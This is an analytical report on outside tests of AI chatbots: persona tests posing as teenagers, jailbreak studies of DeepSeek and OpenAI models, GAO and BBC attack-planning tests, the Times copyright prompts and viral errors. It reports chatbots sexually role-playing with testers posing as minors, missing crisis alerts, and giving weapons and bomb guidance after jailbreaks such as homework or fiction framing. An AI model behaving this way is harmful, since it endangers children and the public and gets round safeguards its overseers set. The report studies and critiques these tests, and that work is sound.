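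OpenAI didn't directly address the findings. It told the Associated Press that it was working on "getting these kinds of scenarios right" and on better detection of distress. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, but the test was at most a small part of the reason. OpenAI had announced the controls a week after it was sued in late August by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT.

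### Meta's 0.02%

Meta responded much more sharply to an earlier test. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that its testers had held hundreds of conversations with Meta's chatbots over several months. Some testers posed as minors, and the chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with them, sometimes in the voices of celebrities. Meta called this use of its product "so manufactured" as to be hypothetical, and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses its chatbots gave to users under 18 in a 30-day period. It still blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with its main assistant and curbed explicit conversations in the celebrity voices.

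Meta's reply makes one claim about effort and another about rarity. The claim about effort is doubtful. The whole investigation took hundreds of conversations over months, but that doesn't show how hard a tester had to work to produce any single failure. South Carolina Attorney General (2025), a letter to Meta that 27 other states joined, recounts an exchange from the *Journal*'s story in which a chatbot playing the wrestler John Cena asked a "14-year-old girl" whether she was ready and went ahead after she reassured it. A real 14-year-old could type the same reassurance.

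The claim about rarity deserves more respect, because 0.02% is a prevalence figure, which outside testers can almost never produce. But outsiders can't check it, and it is easy to misread. It means one response in 5,000. If minors had received 100 million responses in those 30 days (a made-up number), 20,000 of them would have been sexual, or nearly 670 a day. Those could have gone to 20,000 different children, or they could have come from only 500 conversations, if a typical sexual role-play ran to 40 responses. The percentage doesn't show how many children were involved, which is what a parent would want to know.

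The denominator also includes every homework question and recipe request. A chatbot that minors use mostly for homework could have a tiny share of sexual responses and still comply nearly every time a minor starts a romantic role-play. The figure depends on Meta knowing who is under 18, so it presumably leaves out children who gave a false age.

Whether this failure matters less because it is rare depends on how burdensome it would be to prevent. Sexual role-play with a consenting adult may not be a failure at all, but with a 14-year-old almost any rate above zero is hard to defend if the company can switch the feature off for minors. Meta did so within weeks of the *Journal*'s questions, with little burden on anyone. Rarity is a much better argument against more burdensome remedies, such as checking every adult's identity or banning teenagers from chatbots.

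Meta was also using this method. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) summarises a WIRED investigation into a Meta project called Cannes. Contractors created dummy accounts and posed as minors to ask ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI about suicide, sex, drugs and eating disorders. One round, completed in August 2025, involved more than 45,000 prompts, 750 times as many as the Center wrote for its three teenagers. Meta called this "a responsible, industry-standard practice" and denied training its models on the answers. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence, disagreed that a months-long effort with accounts posing as children was standard. Some contractors worried that sexual prompts involving minors could produce illegal material.

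The project doesn't make the *Journal*'s test any more representative, but it weakens Meta's reply. Meta paid for 45,000 messages from invented children, so it presumably considered them informative.

### Companion characters and teen modes

In September 2025 two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, reported on a test of Character.AI, an app on which users create characters and chat with them. Adults using accounts registered to children spent 50 hours talking with 50 characters. The groups logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes, and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation. Parents can easily picture a rate per hour, but the testers were looking for harmful interactions, and a child who spent an hour chatting with a cartoon character about school might encounter none.

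In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, citing news reports and questions from regulators. By then the families of several children were suing the company, so the tests were at most one cause of the decision. Giella quotes the company in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* as saying that its steps were more conservative in many respects than those of its peers.

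On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that it turns on for accounts known or suspected to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, had tested ChatGPT with its own set of teenage prompts in July and early August, and its researchers repeated them on the same kinds of accounts after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which Common Sense published in October, draws on more than 4,000 prompts from the two rounds.

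ChatGPT's new teen mode refused explicit sexual role-play, as OpenAI had promised. But it failed to give more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers considered warranted, and some protections got worse. Adult-registered test accounts never switched to the teen mode, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged the claim. Repeating identical prompts is a good design, much like the one that made the Gender Shades retest persuasive, but it can't separate the effect of the teen mode from that of any general model update in the same weeks. That would require a parallel run on adult accounts.

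Common Sense rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. In August 2025 it had rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk". The newer rating partly reflects promises OpenAI hadn't yet made in 2025, so the change doesn't measure how much worse the chatbot got. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense receives money from OpenAI, though this evidently didn't make the rating lenient.

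The sharpest dispute was over alerts to parents. Common Sense's testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the testers inferred that the system depends on an account's history. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports the result as two alerts in 450 prompts, a poor measure because nobody expects one alert per message. OpenAI replied that much of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active.

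In a second test a few days later, the Center, which renamed itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm this year, linked four ChatGPT accounts for 13-year-olds to parent accounts in the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada. Brinsa's commentary on chatbot failures, *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, reports that the researchers waited at least a day before starting. OpenAI notified the British and Irish parents less than 15 minutes after the testers first brought up suicide or self-harm, but the US and Canadian parents had received nothing after at least five days.

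After the wait, two of four parents received alerts, compared with none of a dozen, a difference that would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. OpenAI may therefore have been partly right that new links need time to take effect. The alerts also count against the idea that an account needs weeks of sensitive history. But the other two parents received nothing despite the wait, so OpenAI's explanation can't account for every missing alert.

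Because all these testers sent deliberately alarming messages, they could count missed alerts but not false alarms. An alert system that never missed a crisis would also report many teenagers who were writing a story or asking about a friend, and some of them would stop asking such questions. Estimating how many teenagers would be wrongly reported requires data from ordinary conversations, which OpenAI has and the testers don't.

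The Center's 2026 study, *Safety Not Found*, found that 41% of responses were harmful, rising to 82% with simple ways round the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). Brinsa explains that the researchers put 30 questions to each of the four accounts and judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the other 71, often presenting the question as homework or fiction, and got a harmful answer in 49 of those (69%). The count slightly favors OpenAI because the researchers scored as safe the attempts they couldn't finish after the company paused the Irish account.

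The fall from 53% to 41% doesn't show a year's progress, because the questions were different and the 2025 test used the API, while the 2026 test used a teenager's account on the consumer app. OpenAI said that it was reviewing the findings and that the method isn't applied consistently across AI products. That is a fair objection to ranking the products, but it has no bearing on the finding that OpenAI's own alerts failed to arrive.

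### What officials did with the transcripts

State attorneys general were quick to use persona tests, because they enforce consumer protection law and a transcript can suggest that a company has misled parents. The 28-state letter to Meta followed the *Journal*'s story by a month, and 22 of its 26 footnotes cite the story. In it, the attorneys general asked Meta six questions, including whether it had removed guardrails to allow sexual role-play. No other official action on chatbots and children relies so heavily on one staged test. But the attorneys general also used the *Journal*'s report that Meta's own staff had warned against loosening the limits.

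Stronger evidence came in August 2025, when Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages. The leak made it harder to dismiss the *Journal*'s result as hypothetical, since some of what the testers had found was close to what the rules allowed. The main objection to persona tests, that the results depend on the tester's choice of prompts, also doesn't apply to a leaked rule.

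Later that month, attorneys general from 44 jurisdictions sent AI companies a letter, published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2025). They relied on the leaked rules and on lawsuits by families. The Louisiana Attorney General quotes the letter's warning: "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

On 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's maker, to explain, among other things, how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children. The FTC issued the orders under its power to gather information for a study, so they were not accusations of lawbreaking. They required the companies to provide their own records, which outside testers lack. The orders came five weeks after "Fake Friend", four weeks after the Reuters story and about two weeks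 after the Raine lawsuit, but it is impossible to tell from the timing which mattered most.

Parents testified at a Senate hearing on 16 September. One of them, Doe (2025), a Texas mother, said hers was the second product liability suit in the country against an AI company for harming a child. Her account of what happened to her autistic son is stronger evidence of harm than any test with an invented 13-year-old, because he was an actual user.

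The documents that followed rely mostly on such cases. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot outputs. The Morristown Minute, a local news site, lists the cases in the letter, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. The Connecticut Attorney General reports that the letter called for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. A month later, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

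Tests have appeared in at least one court file. Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and two days later attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice of their concerns about any sale. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, says the notice quotes a test by two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. In that test, a chatbot posing as a therapist promised the tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." As Jones describes the test, the tester was not posing as a child. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the notice also cites Common Sense's "unacceptable" rating of the app for teenagers.

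Brinsa reports that a bankruptcy filing also quotes a character called Kai, supposedly 21, who tried to move a researcher posing as a 12-year-old to a private chat. That detail is unconfirmed.

The therapist transcript later proved useful in a dispute its testers can't have foreseen, over the company's plan to auction users' chats. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing it. The tests didn't start the states' interest in the company, since the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) dates the investigations to a 2024 lawsuit by the mother of Sewell Setzer, the 14-year-old from Florida.

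In November 2026 Oregon sued OpenAI, alleging that it endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety. The Center claims that its "Fake Friend" research is helping the state's case. The Center has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a test of what a product does is more relevant to whether OpenAI misled parents than to how many children came to harm.

### Bills and the case against them

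The persona tests of 2025 had little influence on SB 243, California's first law on companion chatbots. Its author introduced it in January of that year, before the *Journal*'s story and "Fake Friend" came out, and Setzer's mother campaigned for it. The governor signed it in October, and most of it took effect in January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, tell users they are talking to an AI if they could mistake it for a person, and remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break.

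A second California bill, AB 1064, had a more direct link to the testers because Common Sense sponsored it. It would have kept companion chatbots away from minors unless the makers could show that the product wasn't foreseeably capable of certain harms. The governor vetoed it the same day he signed the first bill, arguing that it could effectively ban teenagers from using these tools. A bereaved mother had backed the law that passed, but that law also required less, so its success doesn't prove that a death persuades legislators better than a test does.

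The number of bills then rose quickly. *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (2026), a review from January, lists proposals in seven states, including Florida and Washington. By August there were nearly 100 state bills on chatbots, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a paper for the think tank ITIF. In Congress, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in October 2025 to bar minors from AI companions. In April 2026, Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz proposed the milder CHATBOT Act, which would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications.

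Ambrose argues that legislators are reacting out of moral panic and copying social media rules that didn't work. She says age checks for all users would make adults hand over more personal information, and content restrictions and bans would cut children off from useful tools. But she accepts that child suicides show a clear need for effective rules, and recommends parental controls, a device setting that identifies the user to apps as a child, and specific measures for conversations about suicide.

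The persona tests support part of this case. None of them estimates how many children receive a harmful answer, and a ban for all minors needs evidence about the balance of harm and benefit across ordinary use, which nobody outside the companies has. But Ambrose's preferred remedy includes parental controls, and the 2026 tests found that one of the most prominent versions often failed to alert parents. It is also much easier to use a persona to test whether a promised safeguard works than to measure how common harmful answers are. If a company promises to warn parents when their child is in crisis, failing to send a warning for two of four test accounts is already a problem.

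In 2025 the Center called for a law requiring companies to publish data on harmful prompts and on how safeguards perform in real use. Such data would be more useful than the Center's own 53% figure, and critics who think the bills go further than the evidence supports have good reason to back the proposal.

Technology companies have helped to write the bills. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that many state proposals had heavy industry input, and that some of those enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. Bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely follow SB 243, which consumer advocates consider industry-friendly. Testers have also drafted proposals with industry. In January 2026 Common Sense and OpenAI merged their rival proposals for a California ballot measure on children and AI, nine months before Common Sense advised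 teenagers to stay off ChatGPT.

NPR also found at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots. Its report opens with Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana died by suicide after using Character.AI. Montoya approached Colorado lawmakers herself to design a law. The exemptions may apply to ChatGPT, the chatbot that children use most. In a 2026 Common Sense survey, 40% of all 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned using it, far more than any other consumer chatbot. The Center's three teenagers also got their answers from ChatGPT.

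## Requests for forbidden content

AI companies publish rules on what their chatbots must not help with, such as making weapons or planning violence, and they train their models to refuse. A jailbreak is an input designed to get past that training and any filters around it. In some persona tests, researchers also ask for forbidden help. In March 2026, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys found that eight of ten popular chatbots would help plan violent attacks, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. But many testers use no persona, because they want to know whether anyone can get the answer.

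### Fifty prompts for DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model reportedly trained for a fraction of what American companies spend. Within days Cisco, which sells network and security products, published a test of R1 that it ran with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania. The team drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and used a program that automatically searches for jailbreaks. The program got R1 to comply with all 50, an "attack success rate" of 100%. The test cost less than $50.

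That rate is the share of requests for which the program found a working jailbreak. It doesn't mean that R1 would answer every harmful question typed in plain words. It also depends on the number of attempts per request, which Cisco's post doesn't give. Suppose one model can be jailbroken by one attempt in ten and another by one in two. With a single attempt per request, the rates would be 10% and 50%, but with 50 independent attempts both would be over 99%, so the test would barely distinguish a fairly robust model from a weak one.

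Cisco also ran the same attack on other models, which makes its result much more useful. ITPro lists five: two from OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1-preview), Llama 3.1 from Meta, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reports that the attack succeeded on 26% of requests with OpenAI's o1 model and 36% with Claude. SecurityWeek adds that the highest rate among the other models was 96%. That is 48 of 50 requests, two fewer than for R1, and chance could easily produce that gap. R1's safeguards were clearly much weaker than o1's, but the test doesn't show that they were uniquely weak. Several readers made this point in the comments under Cisco's post.

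Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised its safety mechanisms. The test can't support that, because the six models differ in many other ways and one made by an American company did almost as badly. DeepSeek may have put little effort into safety training. Cisco also advised businesses to buy third-party guardrails, which it sells, but this commercial interest is no reason to doubt the score. Even a model that gave way on 93% of such requests would give way on all 50 in a test less than 3% of the time.

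### Device bans and an official evaluation

Several governments restricted DeepSeek in the same few weeks, but mostly for reasons other than its responses to harmful requests. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app on 30 January 2025 because it was dissatisfied with the company's answers about personal data. Australia barred it from federal government devices on 4 February, citing national security. Taiwan and several US states, including Texas, imposed similar bans. The main worry was that the app sends users' data to China, where the authorities could demand it. DeepSeek's security was also a concern. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* mentions that the company had reportedly left more than a million records exposed, a problem unrelated to whether R1 refuses harmful requests.

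The privacy and jailbreaking problems also need different remedies. Anyone can download R1 and run it on their own computers. A ministry that did so would send no data to China, but the model would be just as easy to jailbreak. Banning R1 from government phones protects officials' data but doesn't stop someone at home from using it to get help with a weapon. The bans are therefore poor evidence that the 100% figure influenced any government.

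In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's safeguards. The center is the part of NIST that evaluates AI models for the US government. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek model was a newer version of R1, so the result supports Cisco's finding that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak. The gap is far wider than the one between R1 and the worst American model in Cisco's test, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the choice of jailbreak and comparison models. The US government also had a stake in the result, since its commerce secretary used it to warn against relying on foreign AI.

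### One jailbreak, several OpenAI models

The next month, NBC News found similar weaknesses in American models. For *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025), its reporters used a single jailbreak to ask OpenAI's models for dangerous help, including with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They withheld the jailbreak's wording because several of the models still appeared vulnerable to it.

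| Model | How people reached it | Gave way |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT's main model | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5 mini | ChatGPT, after a user reached the message limit | 49% |
| o4-mini | ChatGPT, as an older option | 93% |
| oss-20b and oss-120b | Free download | 243 of 250 (97.2%) |

GPT-5's perfect score overstates how well users were protected. Free users who sent more than ten messages in five hours were moved to GPT-5 mini, so someone GPT-5 had refused could reach a weaker model by sending more messages. Twenty refusals in twenty attempts are also consistent with a true failure rate as high as 14%.

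NBC News also tried the jailbreak on Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, and all four refused to help with weapons. Without that comparison, readers couldn't have known whether the weakness was specific to OpenAI's models or common across the industry. But the comparison favours OpenAI's rivals, because the reporters used a jailbreak already known to work on OpenAI's models, and the other four may be vulnerable to different ones. A program like Cisco's, which searches for jailbreaks itself, makes a fairer comparison.

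### The tests of 2026

Senator Maggie Hassan asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to look into malicious uses of AI. In spring 2026 its investigators covertly tested the four most used platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, made public on 18 November, reports that all four produced feasible plans for an attack, two with a homemade bomb and two on the electrical grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards responded at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got round them with common techniques.

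ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators assigned each platform to one scenario at random and ran it once. All four runs succeeded, which suggests that a persistent tester usually gets past the safeguards, since a method that worked half the time would succeed four times in a row only about 6% of the time. But the design can't be used to rank the companies, and Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) notes that GAO's summary doesn't reveal which platform produced which plan. Withholding this sensibly protects the public, but it also spares each company the embarrassment that seems to have worked in Gender Shades.

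The BBC published a similar investigation in December. *La BBC logra que dos asistentes de IA le den instrucciones correctas* (Vázquez, 2026) reports that chatbot specialists got past the protections of Gemini and Grok and obtained instructions for a bomb. According to *BBC Investigation* (Faisal, 2026), the BBC obtained the instructions in April, and a licensed explosives specialist then built the device and detonated it at a controlled site. When the BBC retried the same jailbreaks four months later, most of the models refused. In October, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety firm, used similar public techniques to get around the safeguards of many models again.

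A jailbreak test can show that somebody got past a safeguard on a given date. The retests suggest that companies fix the jailbreaks that reporters find, but other jailbreaks remain. Repairs are even harder for downloadable models, because a company can't change the copies that people already have.

### Whether the answers would help an attacker

Anthropic and OpenAI both dispute the danger. When the *New York Times* reported on experts' stress tests of chatbots in 2026, Alex Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished plausible-sounding text from what a person would need to act, according to Futurism. OpenAI argued that such tests don't meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. These are fair objections to many published tests, because a scorer who counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a success will also count nonsense.

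Some testers have checked whether the answers would work. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, read ten of the answers about bioweapons that NBC News had obtained from oss-120b. She found that individual steps often looked correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and probably wouldn't have worked together. GAO consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander, and judged the plans it had obtained to be viable. The BBC ran the most direct check, which included a detonation, but its specialist already knew how to handle explosives, so the result doesn't show what a novice could have done.

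Correct instructions may still add little to what a search engine gives. Researchers call the extra help "uplift", and measuring it requires a control group. NBC News describes a study that Anthropic commissioned in spring 2025. Two groups of eight to ten people without relevant experience spent two days planning how to make or acquire a bioweapon, one with ordinary internet access and the other with Claude Opus 4. Neither group produced a plan that would clearly have caused mass casualties, but the group with Claude did better. With so few people, the size of the advantage is uncertain.

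GAO acknowledged that the information in its plans "wasn't new", but claimed that the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. This is plausible, and it could matter a great deal to a busy or impatient attacker. However, GAO's summary mentions no control group that tried the same task with a search engine, so we can't tell from it how much time the platforms saved.

Jailbreak tests cannot show how many people would seek forbidden content. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, summarising the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that hundreds of users had made such requests since summer 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI staff thought a high-school biology student could follow. They are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, but the hundreds who asked made real requests of the kind testers had staged. OpenAI suspended the accounts.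 It had told NBC News that asking for help with mass harm breaks its usage policies and that repeat offenders might be banned. That is a weak deterrent if GAO's investigators could continue after safeguards that included suspensions.

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Bot Mutiny reports that on 30 October OpenAI announced new limits on what ChatGPT says about violence and weapons. By then, GAO had finished its report and offered to share its findings with companies on request, but there is no evidence that the test prompted the new limits.

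### The New York Times's prompts

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and its complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing the newspaper's own articles almost word for word. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case, saying that the *Times* had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). It didn't accuse the *Times* of breaking any anti-hacking law. More specifically, OpenAI said the *Times* had used "deceptive prompts" that violated its terms of use, according to Carrier Management (2024).

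OpenAI also argued that the newspaper had exploited a bug and fed its own articles to the chatbot. "Normal people do not use OpenAI's products this way," it said in the filing, which The Verge quotes. The *Times* replied in March that the first few words or sentences of an article had been enough to make the chatbot produce the rest, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) reports. The newspaper described its prompting as a way to detect theft of its work.

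The two sides were largely arguing about different things. A model that can continue an article from its opening lines has in some sense memorised the text, and a single clear example is good evidence of that, however odd the prompt. OpenAI's objection is strong on the separate question of how often readers use ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall, because a reader who can paste in the start of an article has often found the article already.

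In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the main claims proceed. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) notes that he cited the plaintiffs' many examples of outputs, including more than 100 pages attached to the *Times*'s complaint. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Stein was deciding only whether the claims were plausible, not whether the newspaper had prompted ChatGPT fairly.

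The court has since given the plaintiffs access to ChatGPT conversations, which outside testers almost never get. The plaintiffs asked for 120 million, OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, and the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered the company to hand over a sample of that size. Stein upheld her order, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one conversation in a million, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 20 cases. The parties can therefore test OpenAI's claim about normal people directly, but a protective order covers the material and the public may never see the count.

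Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that by November 2026 the publishers in the case, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were waiting for a ruling on whether training on those works was fair use. The answer depends partly on whether ChatGPT's output competes with the originals, so the judge may still have to decide how much weight to give staged prompts compared with the logs.

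## Single errors that spread widely

Most of the testers described so far chose their inputs and could have reported how many they tried, but a viral screenshot usually comes from a crowd. Thousands of people try a new product, some with deliberately odd questions, and post the answers that amuse or anger them. Few people post ordinary, correct answers, so nobody counts the successes.

A product can be very accurate and still produce a new embarrassing answer every day. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a search engine answers a billion ordinary questions a day with AI and gets one in a million absurdly wrong. It also receives a million questions a day from people trying to trip it up, and it gives absurd answers to one in a thousand of those. Ordinary users post 2% of the absurd answers they receive, while the people trying to trip it up post half of theirs.

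| | Ordinary questions | Questions meant to trip it up |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a day | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Absurd answers a day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Screenshots posted a day | 20 | 500 |

If one screenshot in 500 spreads widely, the public sees about one new absurd answer a day, and 96% of the screenshots come from 0.1% of the traffic. Even if the company made the product ten times more reliable on both kinds of question, there would still be a 95% chance of at least one viral error in a given month. An occasional viral error is therefore almost no guide to whether a product is good or improving.

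People are also more likely to share errors that look wrong, so the errors that spread are often the ones least likely to fool anybody. An answer about eating rocks is funny because every reader can see the mistake, whereas a wrong range for a blood test looks like any other number.

### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google released AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes at the top of the search results, to everyone in the US. Within a week, users were sharing summaries that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to hold the cheese on and eating a rock a day for its minerals. Others could reproduce some of these answers. Gizmodo received one about glue on pizza and one suggesting that Barack Obama was Muslim, and a reporter who asked about rocks was told to choose the right ones, according to Fortune (2024).

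Other screenshots were probably fakes. Quartz describes one in which Google's summary suggested that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. Google wrote in *AI Overviews*, a post published on 30 May, that dangerous summaries about depression, smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars had never appeared. It advised anyone who saw such a screenshot to run the search themselves. But Google was removing bad answers at the time, so a search that didn't reproduce the summary could mean either that the screenshot was fake or that Google had fixed the problem. Only Google has the logs that would show which.

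Google's main defence was that the queries were rare. Almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and one of the few pages on the subject was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. This defence is good for the rocks answer but weaker for the glue answer, because keeping cheese on a pizza is an ordinary cooking problem. That summary went wrong because it presented a joke from a discussion forum as real advice.

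Google also reported in the post that it had found a violation of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. At that rate, a billion such queries could include up to about 140 violations, which agrees with the arithmetic above. But the figure isn't an error rate, because the policies cover harmful or obscene content and a summary can be wrong without violating them.

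Online jokes led Google to change the product within about two weeks. It made more than a dozen changes, which included getting better at detecting nonsensical queries, using less satire and fewer forum posts, and restricting the summaries on health topics. The changes didn't work completely, since Fortune was still writing about the glue answer in mid-June.

Google also claimed that AI Overviews generally don't invent things, because the company built them to show only information that top web results support. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared the summaries with the pages they cite and found that those pages didn't support about one claim in nine (reported in Petrova, 2026, *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*). An unsupported claim may still be true, but the result is hard to reconcile with Google's description.

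The best-known accuracy figure comes from a test done for the *New York Times*, in which 91% of the summaries from 4,326 searches were correct in February 2026, according to The Decoder. Search Engine Land applied the other 9% to Google's 5 trillion searches a year and concluded that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. The calculation gives about 51 million, but only if every search produces a summary and is as hard as a benchmark question. Like a viral screenshot, multiplying a test's failure rate by total traffic exaggerates how common errors are.

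### Health answers in 2026

In January 2026 the *Guardian* tested the same product more carefully. According to Search Engine Journal, the newspaper tried a range of health queries and asked health organisations to review the summaries. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK said the advice that patients should avoid high-fat foods was "completely incorrect" and that following it could leave someone too unwell for treatment. Reviewers at the mental health charity Mind found dangerous advice about psychosis and eating disorders.

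Patients might well ask these questions, and the judges knew the subject, so two of the objections to the glue screenshots do not apply to this test. It still does not provide a failure rate, because the newspaper was looking for bad answers.

Google then removed the summaries for two queries about the normal range for liver tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that both were gone. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reported that slightly reworded versions of the queries could still bring up a summary. Google had written in 2024 that it doesn't simply fix queries one by one. The visible changes here looked much like one-by-one fixes, but the company doesn't comment on individual removals and may also have made wider changes.

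### Gemini's historical figures

In February 2024, users of X posted pictures in which Google's Gemini chatbot showed America's founding fathers, popes and Vikings as people of the wrong race or sex. The Verge reproduced the problem by asking for a US senator from the 1800s, and the results included women who appeared to be Black and Native American. Google apologised and paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. It said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to exclude prompts for which a range made no sense.

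Google's explanation gives the Gemini screenshots more weight than the glue answer. The glue answer came from a bad web page that most recipe searches would never run into. Google's tuning affected every prompt of a certain kind, so one odd picture was good evidence of how Gemini would treat similar requests. When a company confirms a systematic cause, we can know the failure is common for those prompts without measuring a failure rate.

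On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The findings in California's body camera law mention no particular test, but the order (Federal Register, 2025) gives three examples of AI outputs. One is the case of the historical figures. In another, a model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. In the third, a model objected to "misgendering" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, which matches a Gemini reply that spread in early 2024.

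The order doesn't name the models, date the examples or estimate how common such outputs are. TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* traces the historical images to Gemini and to Meta's Imagine tool. The images were more than a year old when Trump signed the order, and Google had been working on a fix since the pause. They fairly illustrate how a training choice can affect accuracy, but they are weak evidence about the products agencies could buy in 2025. The nuclear example is weaker still, because no one needs a chatbot's help with that decision.

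The order restricts what federal agencies buy, not private use. *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI* (2025), on the conservative legal blog Legal Insurrection, summarises it as a ban on systems that default to "anti-white or extreme ideologies". The administration had been dismantling diversity programmes since its first day in office, so it might well have issued a similar order without the pictures. But the pictures gave it an example that most readers would already have seen and that Google had admitted was a mistake.

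### A ranking of presidents

Two weeks before the order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded documents from four AI companies over a test by MRC Free Speech America. The group is part of the Media Research Center, a conservative organisation that campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias. On 23 June 2025, it asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. MRC Free Speech America (2025) reported that Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI put Trump last. Grok and DeepSeek put him first, and Microsoft's Copilot refused to answer.

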